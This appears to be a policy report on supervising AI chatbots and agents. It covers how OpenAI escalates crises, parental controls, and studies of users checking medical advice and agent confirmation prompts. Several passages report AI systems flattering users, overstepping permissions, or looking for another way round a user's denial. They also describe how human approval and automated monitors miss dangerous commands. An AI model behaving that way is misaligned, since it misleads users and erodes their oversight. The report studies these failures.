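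In hindsight, OpenAI should have made the call, which would have taken little effort and could have saved eight lives. But a general policy would also apply to everyone else who looks similar. Suppose 12 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users will commit a mass attack in the next year, and OpenAI's software and staff pick out 11 of them, along with one in a million of the other users. The police would receive about 1,200 names, and roughly one in 110 would belong to a future attacker.

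Police forces around the world could easily handle 1,200 reports a year, and some of the other people reported might need help or be planning lesser violence. But an error rate of one user in a million is hard to achieve. If OpenAI wrongly picked out one in 10,000, it would send the police 120,000 names to find the same 11 attackers.

### How OpenAI escalates a case now

OpenAI describes separate routes for teenagers, adults who may harm themselves, and users who may harm others.

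| | Parent alert | Trusted Contact | Police referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Teenagers with an account linked to a parent's | Adults who have named a contact | Any user |
| Threshold | Possible signs of acute distress | Talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Who checks | Trained reviewers | A small, specially trained team | A reviewer, then investigators using structured criteria, with expert advice on difficult cases |
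| How the message arrives | Email, text message, push notification or all three | Email, text message or in-app notification | Direct contact with police, at least in Canada |

The adult route requires the most preparation by the user. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. Software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
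3. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. If the review team agrees that the concern is serious, the contact receives the notice, with a link to advice on having a difficult conversation.

The warning in step 3 addresses part of Jeremy Daum's objection to China's human takeover, because nobody steps in without notice. It may also prompt the user to call their contact before anyone at OpenAI has read the case. But OpenAI lets users remove their contact at any time, so a user who wants to be left alone could presumably remove the contact after seeing the warning. If a user never names a contact, OpenAI sends no alert.

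OpenAI's one-hour target for these reviews is fast compared with the months over which Raine's parents say he discussed suicide, but it can be too slow for a sudden crisis. Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients after suicide attempts, and nearly half said they had made the attempt within ten minutes of the thought that led to it. In a crisis that short, the chatbot's immediate reply matters more than the reviewer's, unless the software detected an earlier crisis.

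Referral to police has changed most since Tumbler Ridge. According to *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), when OpenAI reviewed Van Rootselaar's account, it required an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before contacting police. The company still looks for imminent and credible risk, but a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. OpenAI also tries to ban a violent user's other accounts, and it reviews appeals from people who think they were wrongly banned.

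For adults who may harm only themselves, OpenAI's April 2026 policy describes crisis resources and the planned Trusted Contact feature, and doesn't mention police referral. But Altman wrote in September 2025 that OpenAI would try to reach a suicidal minor's parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent.

Governments can also ask OpenAI for data. The company may hand it over in an emergency if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the data is necessary to prevent it, a rule set out in OpenAI's *Law enforcement policy* (2025). The published counts come mostly from this side:

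| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency requests from governments | 10 | 28 |
| Requests for content, such as chats | 75 | 146 |
| Requests for other data | 224 | 620 |

In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in one of the ten emergencies and 62 of the 75 content requests, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. The later figures come from the company's *Trust & transparency* page. The headline figures on that page do not include how often OpenAI itself contacted the police about violence, how many alerts it sent to parents or trusted contacts, or what happened next. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can tell even roughly how many referrals a year the new criteria for contacting the police produce.

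The same page lists 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but it has no general requirement to report threats of violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) considers a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that leaving these decisions to companies is risky and that the law should require them to report violent threats.

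A reporting duty would be harder to apply to threats than to abuse images. Software can match a known illegal image against a database, but it can't do this with a sentence about wanting to hurt a classmate. If companies faced penalties only for failing to report, they would probably report far too many people.

### Does reaching out help?

Crisis lines probably help many callers, though the evidence is limited. Gould and colleagues (2007) followed suicidal callers to eight American crisis centres and found that they felt less hopeless and less intent on dying by the end of the call. When the researchers later asked an open question about what had helped, about 12% said the call had stopped them from killing or harming themselves. The study had no comparison group, because researchers can't ethically refuse to answer half the calls, so some callers might have improved anyway.

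A company can also make people more likely to use a crisis line. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) tested this on an online peer-support service whose software detected users in crisis. Some users received only a list of crisis services. Others also had a short automated exchange about what might stop them from calling, such as a fear that the police would come. The second group was 23% more likely to report using a crisis service. A chatbot could have the same exchange within seconds and without a human reviewer, so it is a useful benchmark for more expensive interventions.

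The evidence on whether contact after a crisis prevents suicide is mixed. Fleischmann and colleagues (2008) ran a trial with 1,867 people in five countries who had attempted suicide. Half received an hour of information and nine follow-up calls or visits over 18 months. In that group, 0.2% died by suicide, compared with 2.2% of those who received only usual care. But when Milner and colleagues (2015) pooled trials of brief contact such as calls, letters and postcards, they found no clear reduction in suicides.

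The closest parallel to an uninvited message from a chatbot company is a trial in which Simon and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 18,882 American patients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. Some were offered extra care by online message, some were offered a short online course in coping skills, and the rest received only their usual care. The extra care made no clear difference to the risk of self-harm, but patients offered the course had a 29% higher risk than those who received usual care.

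Nobody knows quite why. Perhaps a brief course felt dismissive to someone in serious pain. The trial shows that a kind, well-designed offer of help can fail, so companies should test their alerts before assuming they work. It tested light online programmes, so it doesn't show that a call from a friend would do harm.

Social media companies have sent suicide alerts for years and published little about the results. Facebook began using software to detect suicidal posts in 2017 and said a year later it had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people. Like Gaggle's count of lives saved, this figure doesn't measure what would have happened without the alerts, and Facebook has never published a comparison with similar people who weren't visited.

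In 2014 the British charity Samaritans tried alerting friends with Radar, an app that scanned the tweets of people a user followed and emailed the user about worrying ones. The people whose tweets it scanned had not agreed to this, and some feared it would alert bullies when they were vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the app after just over a week. Trusted Contact avoids this problem by letting the person at risk choose who is alerted, but it reaches fewer people as a result.

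### What can go wrong when the police arrive

In the most urgent cases, there may be no better option than sending the police. An officer can break down a door and get an unconscious person to hospital, which a friend who lives far away can't do.

Police officers sometimes kill the people they are sent to check on. The Washington Post counted 178 cases in the United States from 2019 to 2021 in which officers shot dead someone they had been called to help. In Canada, an officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore, aged 26, during a wellness check in June 2020. Police carry out so many of these checks that the risk of death in any one is small. The risk is probably higher for people who are psychotic, armed or afraid of the police, and a company employee reading a transcript may not know whether any of these is true of the user.

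Forced hospital treatment is a more common consequence. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied people in one Pennsylvania county whom doctors had evaluated for involuntary hospitalisation. Some doctors commit patients more readily than others, and which doctor a patient sees is largely a matter of chance, so the researchers could compare similar people who were and were not hospitalised. In cases where doctors might reasonably disagree, hospitalisation nearly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the following three months.

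That result doesn't apply to patients every doctor would admit, and forced treatment may well save many of them. But lowering the threshold for calling the police mostly adds doubtful cases, so the additional people OpenAI would refer are more like the patients hospitalisation seemed to harm.

Crisis lines rarely involve the police. The American 988 line reports that fewer than 2% of contacts lead to an emergency dispatch. In most other cases, counsellors talk with the caller about how to stay safe. A chatbot company's reviewer usually can't do this. A company could have its reviewers offer the user a live conversation with a trained counsellor, and call the police only if the user refused and the danger was immediate. This would resemble China's abandoned takeover, except that the user could refuse.

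### Strangers reading intimate conversations

Reviewing flagged messages also reduces users' privacy. At the 0.1% false positive rate used earlier, staff would open about 4.4 million harmless ChatGPT messages a day. Many would be intimate, because software designed to detect despair also flags messages about grief, intrusive memories and arguments with a spouse. Most of the users who wrote them would never learn that anyone had read them.

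OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and requires them to keep it confidential. It also hides usernames from the contractors who rate its chats, but a conversation that mentions the user's employer, illness and home town may still identify them. Business Insider reported in August 2025 that contractors working on Meta's chatbot had seen users' names, phone numbers and other identifying details.

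Reading chats to prevent a death is easier to defend than reading them to improve a product. A company could separate the two jobs by letting its safety team see identifiable conversations only after a serious flag, and never showing them to the contractors who review chats for product improvement. A supervision mandate could require this separation at little cost.

Companies can also use privacy to shield themselves. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share Van Rootselaar's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI later cited the province's privacy law when it tried to keep the logs sealed. Corley noted that the province opposed the sealing and that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest.

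### Do people disclose less when someone is watching?

People seem to reveal more when they believe no person is listening. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas and colleagues had participants talk to an animated interviewer on a screen, telling some that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid to disclose things and showed more sadness. This is probably part of why people confide in chatbots.

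Fear of consequences can have a larger effect on what people disclose. Warner and colleagues (2011) found that American soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often on an anonymous survey as on the Army's routine health screening after deployment. The soldiers had careers to protect, so ordinary chatbot users might hold back less. Still, Blanchard and Farber (2020) found that therapy clients who hid suicidal thoughts often did so because they feared forced hospitalisation.

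This can reverse the benefit of supervision. Let *a* be the chance that the chatbot's own reply averts a harm when a user discloses the danger, and *b* the extra chance that a human response adds. If people who hide their thoughts get no benefit, supervision prevents more harm only when

share of users who still disclose > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Suppose the chatbot's reply averts 5% of harms and human action averts another 15%. Supervision is then worthwhile if more than 25% of the people who would disclose without it still do so with it. If the chatbot averts 10% and human action adds only 5%, more than 67% must still disclose. In the soldiers' case the share was between 25% and 50%, which would be enough in the first example but not in the second.

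The effect on disclosure probably depends on who is watching and what they might do. A user who has chosen their sister as a trusted contact may not mind being reviewed, while one who expects a police visit may say nothing. Researchers could measure this fairly easily by telling randomly chosen users about different forms of review and comparing how much they disclose. Hiding the review might keep disclosure high for a while, but it would be dishonest, and the first widely reported police visit would reveal it.

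### Warrants and the comparison with therapy

Privacy advocates want to limit what the police can learn from chatbots. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is model legislation written for the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. It would let a government body compel a company to hand over chats only with a wiretap warrant. In the United States, such a warrant is harder to get than an ordinary search warrant, because investigators usually have to show that other methods have failed or are unlikely to work.

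The bill's summary says this would prevent companies from giving the police access to chats without the proper warrant. The legal text is narrower and restricts only what governments may *compel*. Under this bill, OpenAI could apparently still have called the Canadian police about Van Rootselaar. The bill also lets companies process chats for user safety, so it would not stop them from reviewing flagged chats.

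Another part of the bill could lead companies to monitor more. It would make a company liable for injuries its chatbot causes to users, even if the company had taken all reasonable care. That liability would give companies a strong reason to look for users in danger and intervene early. Winters and colleagues would also forbid chatbots to imply that conversations are confidential like those with a licensed professional.

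Existing law may protect chats less than users expect. The US Stored Communications Act limits when some online services may disclose the contents of their users' communications. OpenAI cited the act in the Tumbler Ridge case, but Corley found that the company had not shown that it applies to ChatGPT. Another company could still argue the point better, but for now the finding strengthens the case for a law written specifically for chatbots.

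Supporters of police referral reply that even therapy has limits on confidentiality. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the victim. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court decided that confidentiality can be set aside when an identifiable person or group faces a clear, serious and imminent danger. OpenAI's standard of "imminent and credible" risk is similar. Supporters see little reason for a software company to keep silent when a psychologist may break confidentiality to save a life.

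This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a company should never call the police, but it does less to justify screening everyone's messages. A therapist hears a threat directly from a patient, usually after explaining when they would have to tell someone. They know the patient and can ask what the threat meant. An OpenAI reviewer sees a threat because software has searched the conversations of more than a billion people, and the reviewer has to guess from the text whether the user is serious.

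The facts behind *Tarasoff* also show how little a report can achieve. The psychologist told the campus police that his patient was planning to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Officers questioned the man, thought he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

Requiring therapists to report dangerous patients may have made people less safe. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared American states that adopted mandatory duty-to-warn laws for therapists at different times, and estimated that the laws increased homicides by 5%. Other differences between the states could explain some of that increase. The laws may have led patients to stop mentioning violent thoughts, or therapists to avoid patients who had them. A chatbot user can hide a violent thought at least as easily as a patient can, or switch to a chatbot that runs on their own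 computer, where no company can read the conversation.

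## Can parents and users do the supervising themselves?

Parents and users catch some problems, but far too few for a safety system to rely on them. Few parents use the monitoring tools that social media companies offer. In the best experiment on medical questions, people who consulted a chatbot did no better than people who didn't. People who have to approve an AI's actions one by one soon approve nearly all of them. Companies like this form of supervision partly because parents and users do the work unpaid.

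### What a parent can set and see

OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent invites a teenager to link accounts, and the teenager has to accept. Once the accounts are linked, ChatGPT automatically reduces graphic content and sexual, romantic or violent role-play for the teenager. The parent can also block ChatGPT at certain hours and switch off voice conversations, image generation or the memory of earlier chats.

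These controls let a parent decide in advance how ChatGPT behaves. But the parent can't read the chats, and learns of danger only if OpenAI's reviewers send an alert. In July 2026 OpenAI extended the alerts to more situations, including when a teenager's account is banned for violent activity.

A teenager can quickly get around these controls. OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager unlinks the account, but opening a second, unlinked account triggers no notice. Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post reported in October 2025 that it took about five minutes to get around the controls by logging out and creating a new account on the same computer.

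### How many parents turn controls on

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the share of teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. The figures for social media are low:

- By the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on, according to unnamed sources in a Washington Post report quoted by ITP.live.
- Parents were monitoring fewer than 1% of underage Snapchat users with Snapchat's own tools, and Discord's rate was slightly lower still, according to The Hill.

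A survey by the Family Online Safety Institute found that "adoption remains low" for controls built into devices, according to Fortune (2025).

Suppose 10% of teenagers have linked accounts, and OpenAI's software and reviewers catch 85% of the linked teenagers who are in danger. Alerts would then reach the parents of 8.5% of all teenagers in danger. Perfect detection would raise that to only 10%, while doubling the number of linked accounts would raise it to 17%. The real figure could be lower, because a teenager who is hiding something has a reason to refuse an invitation to link accounts.

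Ipsos (2023) asked parents why they didn't use such tools. Most (60%) said they trusted their children to make good decisions, while 29% didn't know about the tools and 13% thought they didn't work. Trust is a good reason in most families, but a parent can trust a child's judgement and still not know that the child is suicidal.

Better design might reach the 29%. Parent Zone's *Empowered or overwhelmed?* (2026), a British report, found that parents can now locate and turn on controls faster than in 2023, but that the controls differ so much between services that parents may miss important settings. A family whose children use five apps and a chatbot has six sets of controls to learn.

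A company can probably protect many more children by choosing safe settings itself than by asking parents to choose them. Instagram now places everyone under 18 in a Teen Account, which restricts messages and sensitive content by default. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these restrictions, as described in a survey by Ipsos (2025) for Meta. Meta said in April 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept them. This figure isn't quite comparable with the ones above, because keeping a default takes no effort and doesn't mean a parent is watching.

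OpenAI said in 2025 that it was building software to estimate users' ages and would apply its teenage settings when unsure of a user's age. That protects teenagers whose parents have never heard of parental controls, but OpenAI can't alert parents whose contact details it doesn't have.

### Members of the public with medical questions

An adult who uses a chatbot usually has to judge its answers alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. They gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and which of five actions to take, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they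 would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did just as well as these users at choosing the action and had 1.76 times their odds of identifying a relevant condition.

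The transcripts show where the models' knowledge got lost. The middle figure is an average across the three models.

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
| The model mentions it while talking to a participant | 69% |
| The participant names it in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

Roughly 26 percentage points were lost during the conversation, often because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, participants gave only part of the necessary information in their first message. At least another 34 points were lost afterwards, in cases where the model had mentioned a relevant condition but the participant didn't choose it.

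This last step is the closest to supervision, since the user has to separate the model's good suggestions from its bad ones. Participants did this only slightly better than if they had picked at random. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, and of those that participants went on to list, 38.7% were.

Participants also could not spot some errors from within a single conversation. Two of them described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room, and neither could see the other's answer. Still, a few participants did steer the model away from its mistakes, and one held back a symptom to test its suggestions later.

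All three models are now old. A current model would probably ask for the missing symptoms, which should narrow the first gap more than the second. The participants also weren't ill, and someone in real pain may describe it better than a person working from a page of text. But Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how real people would do, so we can't tell from a newer model's higher test scores whether its users are any safer.

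### Users like the answers that mislead them

Users seeking advice on personal matters may prefer the wrong answer, unlike the medical participants, who wanted the right one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people received advice about conflicts with others from either a flattering model or a less flattering one. Those advised by the flattering model rated its replies as higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to come back. They were also less willing to repair the conflict.

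The flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain the effect. The effect appeared across a broad population, not just among vulnerable or inexperienced users.

Users are unlikely to report harmful replies that they enjoy. A user who is told that their sister is entirely to blame will probably press the thumbs-up button. If the company trains the model on those ratings, the user's supervision makes the model worse. Ratings can still help find failures that annoy people, such as a recipe that doesn't work, but they are close to useless for harmful replies that people like.

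### Do warnings help?

Many chatbots display a general warning that they can make mistakes. This is one of the cheapest safety measures, but Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that it has the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. A warning might change whether a user doubts an answer, checks it or relies on it. Their review treats these effects separately, and a person can do any one of the three without the others.

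In one study, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no warning. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the particular falsehoods they were shown. One would expect this from a warning that looks the same beside true and false answers.

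More specific help seems to work better. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch errors in three tasks. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies also reduced reliance on wrong answers, presumably because they make checking easier. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources can also mislead people. In Chanda and colleagues' study, dermatology doctors gave up correct answers most often when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

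The review covers tasks such as shopping, quizzes and diagnosis, so it provides little evidence about companion chatbots. Warnings are likely to work even less well for these chatbots, because users can't look up whether a chatbot really loves them the way they can look up a drug dose.

A warning also does not clearly move responsibility to the user. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot and did not expect the customer to check it against the correct information elsewhere on the airline's website.

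### Asking the user before an AI acts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as buying a plane ticket, deleting files or running code, as well as writing text. Many agents use confirmation prompts, which show the user what the agent is about to do and wait for the user to allow or deny it. This puts a human in the loop at no cost in wages.

The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported earlier in 2026 that users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most of the actions are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which is more informative. They evidently can say no when a prompt is rare and concerns something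 they care about.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice danger. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

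Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands and missed only six that the testers caught. If auto mode and the testers had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, since agents that don't stop for approval do more work and use more of what it sells. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may check more carefully when their own files are at risk. But even if the testers' catch rate of 13.6% doubled, it would still be poor. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in the earlier tests in which Claude had overstepped, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

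As users gain experience, they more often let an AI agent act without their approval. New users of Claude Code do this in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports, and the share rises to more than 40% after about 750 sessions, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. So they are partly moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which may be a sensible use of their attention. The figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

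Other users stop checking prompts because the prompts contain so little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a user may see a request to run a script but not that the script deletes a folder.

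### Ordinary people and a shopping agent

Programmers can at least read an AI agent's commands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases, with prompts that described every action in plain language. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

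One group had to approve every action. A second group had a language model that let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve everything | Model refers some actions | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
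| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that had to approve every action blocked a far larger share than Anthropic's testers did, probably because the session was short, the wording was clear, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. In ordinary use, bad actions would be much rarer, and users would see a great many prompts that look alike.

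The second group's results are the most discouraging, because users approved 46% of the unrequested actions even though the model referred all seven to them in time. Reducing the prompts from 18 to ten did not make people more careful, though someone who saw one prompt a week might be.

Rules failed for a different reason. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that the matter was already under control. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so their self-reports would not have revealed the difference between the groups.

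Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes, since people may welcome an offer of travel insurance they didn't ask for, and no real money was at stake. It is harder to explain why about a third of those who approved everything let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the group that set rules, so the comparison with that group isn't fully randomized.

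A user's refusal doesn't always stop an agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents denied permission look for another way to finish the task. It also warns against software that learns from past approvals, because a user may have clicked "allow" out of habit or fatigue, and the software would make those approvals permanent.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

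Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse the longer people supervise. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

They argue that somebody has to watch an agent while it works, because some of its actions can't be undone and nobody can test every possible sequence of actions beforehand. That person is usually the user, who is also trying to get something done and faces more plans, commands and results than anyone could read. So users take shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary, and over time they lose the habit of checking and then the skill. They also argue that if companies treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents will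 learn to produce whatever tired people approve, which will make careful checking even rarer.

The evidence is uneven. Anthropic's experiment strongly supports the claim that attention fades within a session, but the cause could be ordinary fatigue, which would pass after a night's sleep. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from studies of other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own experience, and early research on brain activity in people who write essays with AI. They describe the training loop as a possibility. The sycophancy experiments and a study they cite of real conversations with Claude make it plausible. Users in that study gave good ratings to chats that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality.

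They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and the user must authorise each step. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the harder task. They also reject the idea that better-behaved agents will soon make oversight unnecessary, because that depends on progress nobody has yet demonstrated.

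The proposed remedies include having people record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one decision, planting known errors to test attention, and scheduling breaks. Another is to have actions approved by someone who does not benefit from them.

Several of these measures need an employer. A person booking a family holiday can't hand over to a colleague after an hour, and always benefits from getting the booking done. A shopping agent that occasionally proposed a bad purchase as a test would probably lose customers. Grouping actions looks more practical at home, and the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage with larger decisions.

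Anthropic agrees with Mitchell and colleagues that people approve too much. Anthropic would let software make the routine decisions, while Mitchell and colleagues want to redesign the work so that people can make them well. For clearly destructive commands, the measured gap between 13.6% and 89% supports Anthropic's approach. The case for software is weaker when the decision depends on what the user wants. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

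### Cars that need a watchful driver

Drivers have been supervising software for about a decade. Tesla released Autopilot in 2015, and by 2023 more than half of new American car models offered partial automation. These systems steer, accelerate and brake, while the driver acts as a "human on the loop" who must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

There is little evidence that this arrangement prevents crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) studied Nissan Rogues in police crash records from 17 states. Cars with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars without any crash avoidance features, and cars that also had partial automation had 62% fewer. The extra reduction may not come from the automation, because it was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system, and the cars that had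 it were more likely to have good headlights. The records also didn't show whether the system was on. Newer systems may be better.

Emergency braking reverses the roles, with the person driving and the software watching for danger. The software can monitor thousands of uneventful kilometres without the boredom that a human supervisor would feel. MITRE reports that emergency braking reduced rear-end injury crashes by nearly 60% in cars from 2021 to 2023.

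The US car safety regulator, NHTSA, analysed 211 crashes involving Autopilot, which killed 14 people and injured 49. It said that when drivers stop paying attention, crashes are often severe because neither the system nor the driver reacts properly. Foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that in some circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision.

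### Making drivers pay attention

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had on American roads, and changed their software to keep drivers more attentive. The recall doesn't seem to have fixed the problem. NHTSA listed 20 crashes in cars with the new software. Its testers could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began if the cabin camera was covered. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

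Warnings change what drivers do, but not always in the intended way. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 14 people who had never used Autopilot drove a Tesla for a month. The car issued a reminder when it detected no hands on the wheel, then louder alarms if the driver didn't respond. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per mile rose by 26%, while the number that escalated to alarms fell by 64% because drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time. They also looked away from the road around the reminders more often than they had at the start.

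The same thing could happen with a chatbot that asks every half hour whether the user would like a break. The company would see users responding promptly and might take that as proof that they were paying attention.

A system that monitors drivers more closely can still fail. The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes two crashes of Fords running BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. In both, the car hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed, and NTSB found that overreliance on automation contributed. Investigators also found that Ford's driver monitoring "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement", Collision Repair Mag reports. Ford replied that the investigators had found no defect or equipment failure. Both statements can be true, because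 the system can work as designed and still depend on something that drivers don't reliably do.

In September 2026 a member of Congress cited 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, including 17 from that year, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). NHTSA was also investigating Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, in about three million cars.

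One design that looks more promising lets drivers make small steering corrections without switching off the partial automation. Drivers of cars with this design were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. This was a survey and did not measure crashes, but it fits the idea that people stay alert when they still do part of the job.

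### Where the comparison with cars fails

Chatting is easier to supervise than driving in two respects. A chatbot waits for each message, so the user is at least present, and the user can take an hour to think about a reply, while a driver may have two seconds to react. Agents are more like cars, since they keep working while the user does something else.

In other respects, chatbots are harder to supervise than driving software. A driver can see that the car is drifting towards a barrier, and has passed a test in recognising such hazards. Chatbot users often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and a delusion or a bad diagnosis gives no visible sign that anything is wrong. A persuasive reply can also change the judgement the user needs to notice the problem, whereas a mistake by driving software doesn't persuade the driver that the barrier isn't there.

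Attention is also easier to measure in a car. A camera can check whether a driver is looking at the road, but a user can read every word of a flattering reply and may still believe it. A company could measure how long people take to approve an agent's action. In Yan's study, people who approved everything spent about eight seconds on each action, which is enough time to read a sentence or two but doesn't show whether they did.

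Nobody records the unnecessary purchases or untreated illnesses that follow a chatbot's bad advice, whereas investigators can count car crashes. NHTSA could question Tesla's recall because it had crash reports and a test centre. To test a new warning or confirmation prompt, a regulator would need an experiment like Anthropic's, with planted dangers and ordinary users, run by someone who doesn't sell the product.

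## What happens when AI products are withheld from the public instead?

A government can withhold a chatbot from the public instead of requiring someone to monitor its conversations. Restricting sales is much cheaper than supervision and easier to enforce. But when regulators and companies have cut off access, some users have bypassed the restriction or switched to another product, and hardly anyone has measured how the rest were affected.

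### Laws for under-18s

Most of the current laws and bills restrict what people under 18 can use.

| Rule | What it withholds | From whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal GUARD Act | AI companions | Everyone under 18, plus adults who don't prove their age | Awaiting a vote in the full Senate |
| New York S9051B | Twelve "unsafe" features, such as flattery | Users under 18, plus adults who don't prove their age | Signed 28 October 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
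| California SB 1119 | Some features by default, such as lasting memory | Children, or all users if the company doesn't determine their ages | Signed 10 September 2026; most duties start 1 July 2027 |
| China's measures | Virtual partners and relatives | Minors | In force since 15 July 2026 |

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. The amended text that the U.S. Congress published in May 2026 defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. The chatbot must also show lasting affection, engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or play a persistent character. The bill would work as follows:

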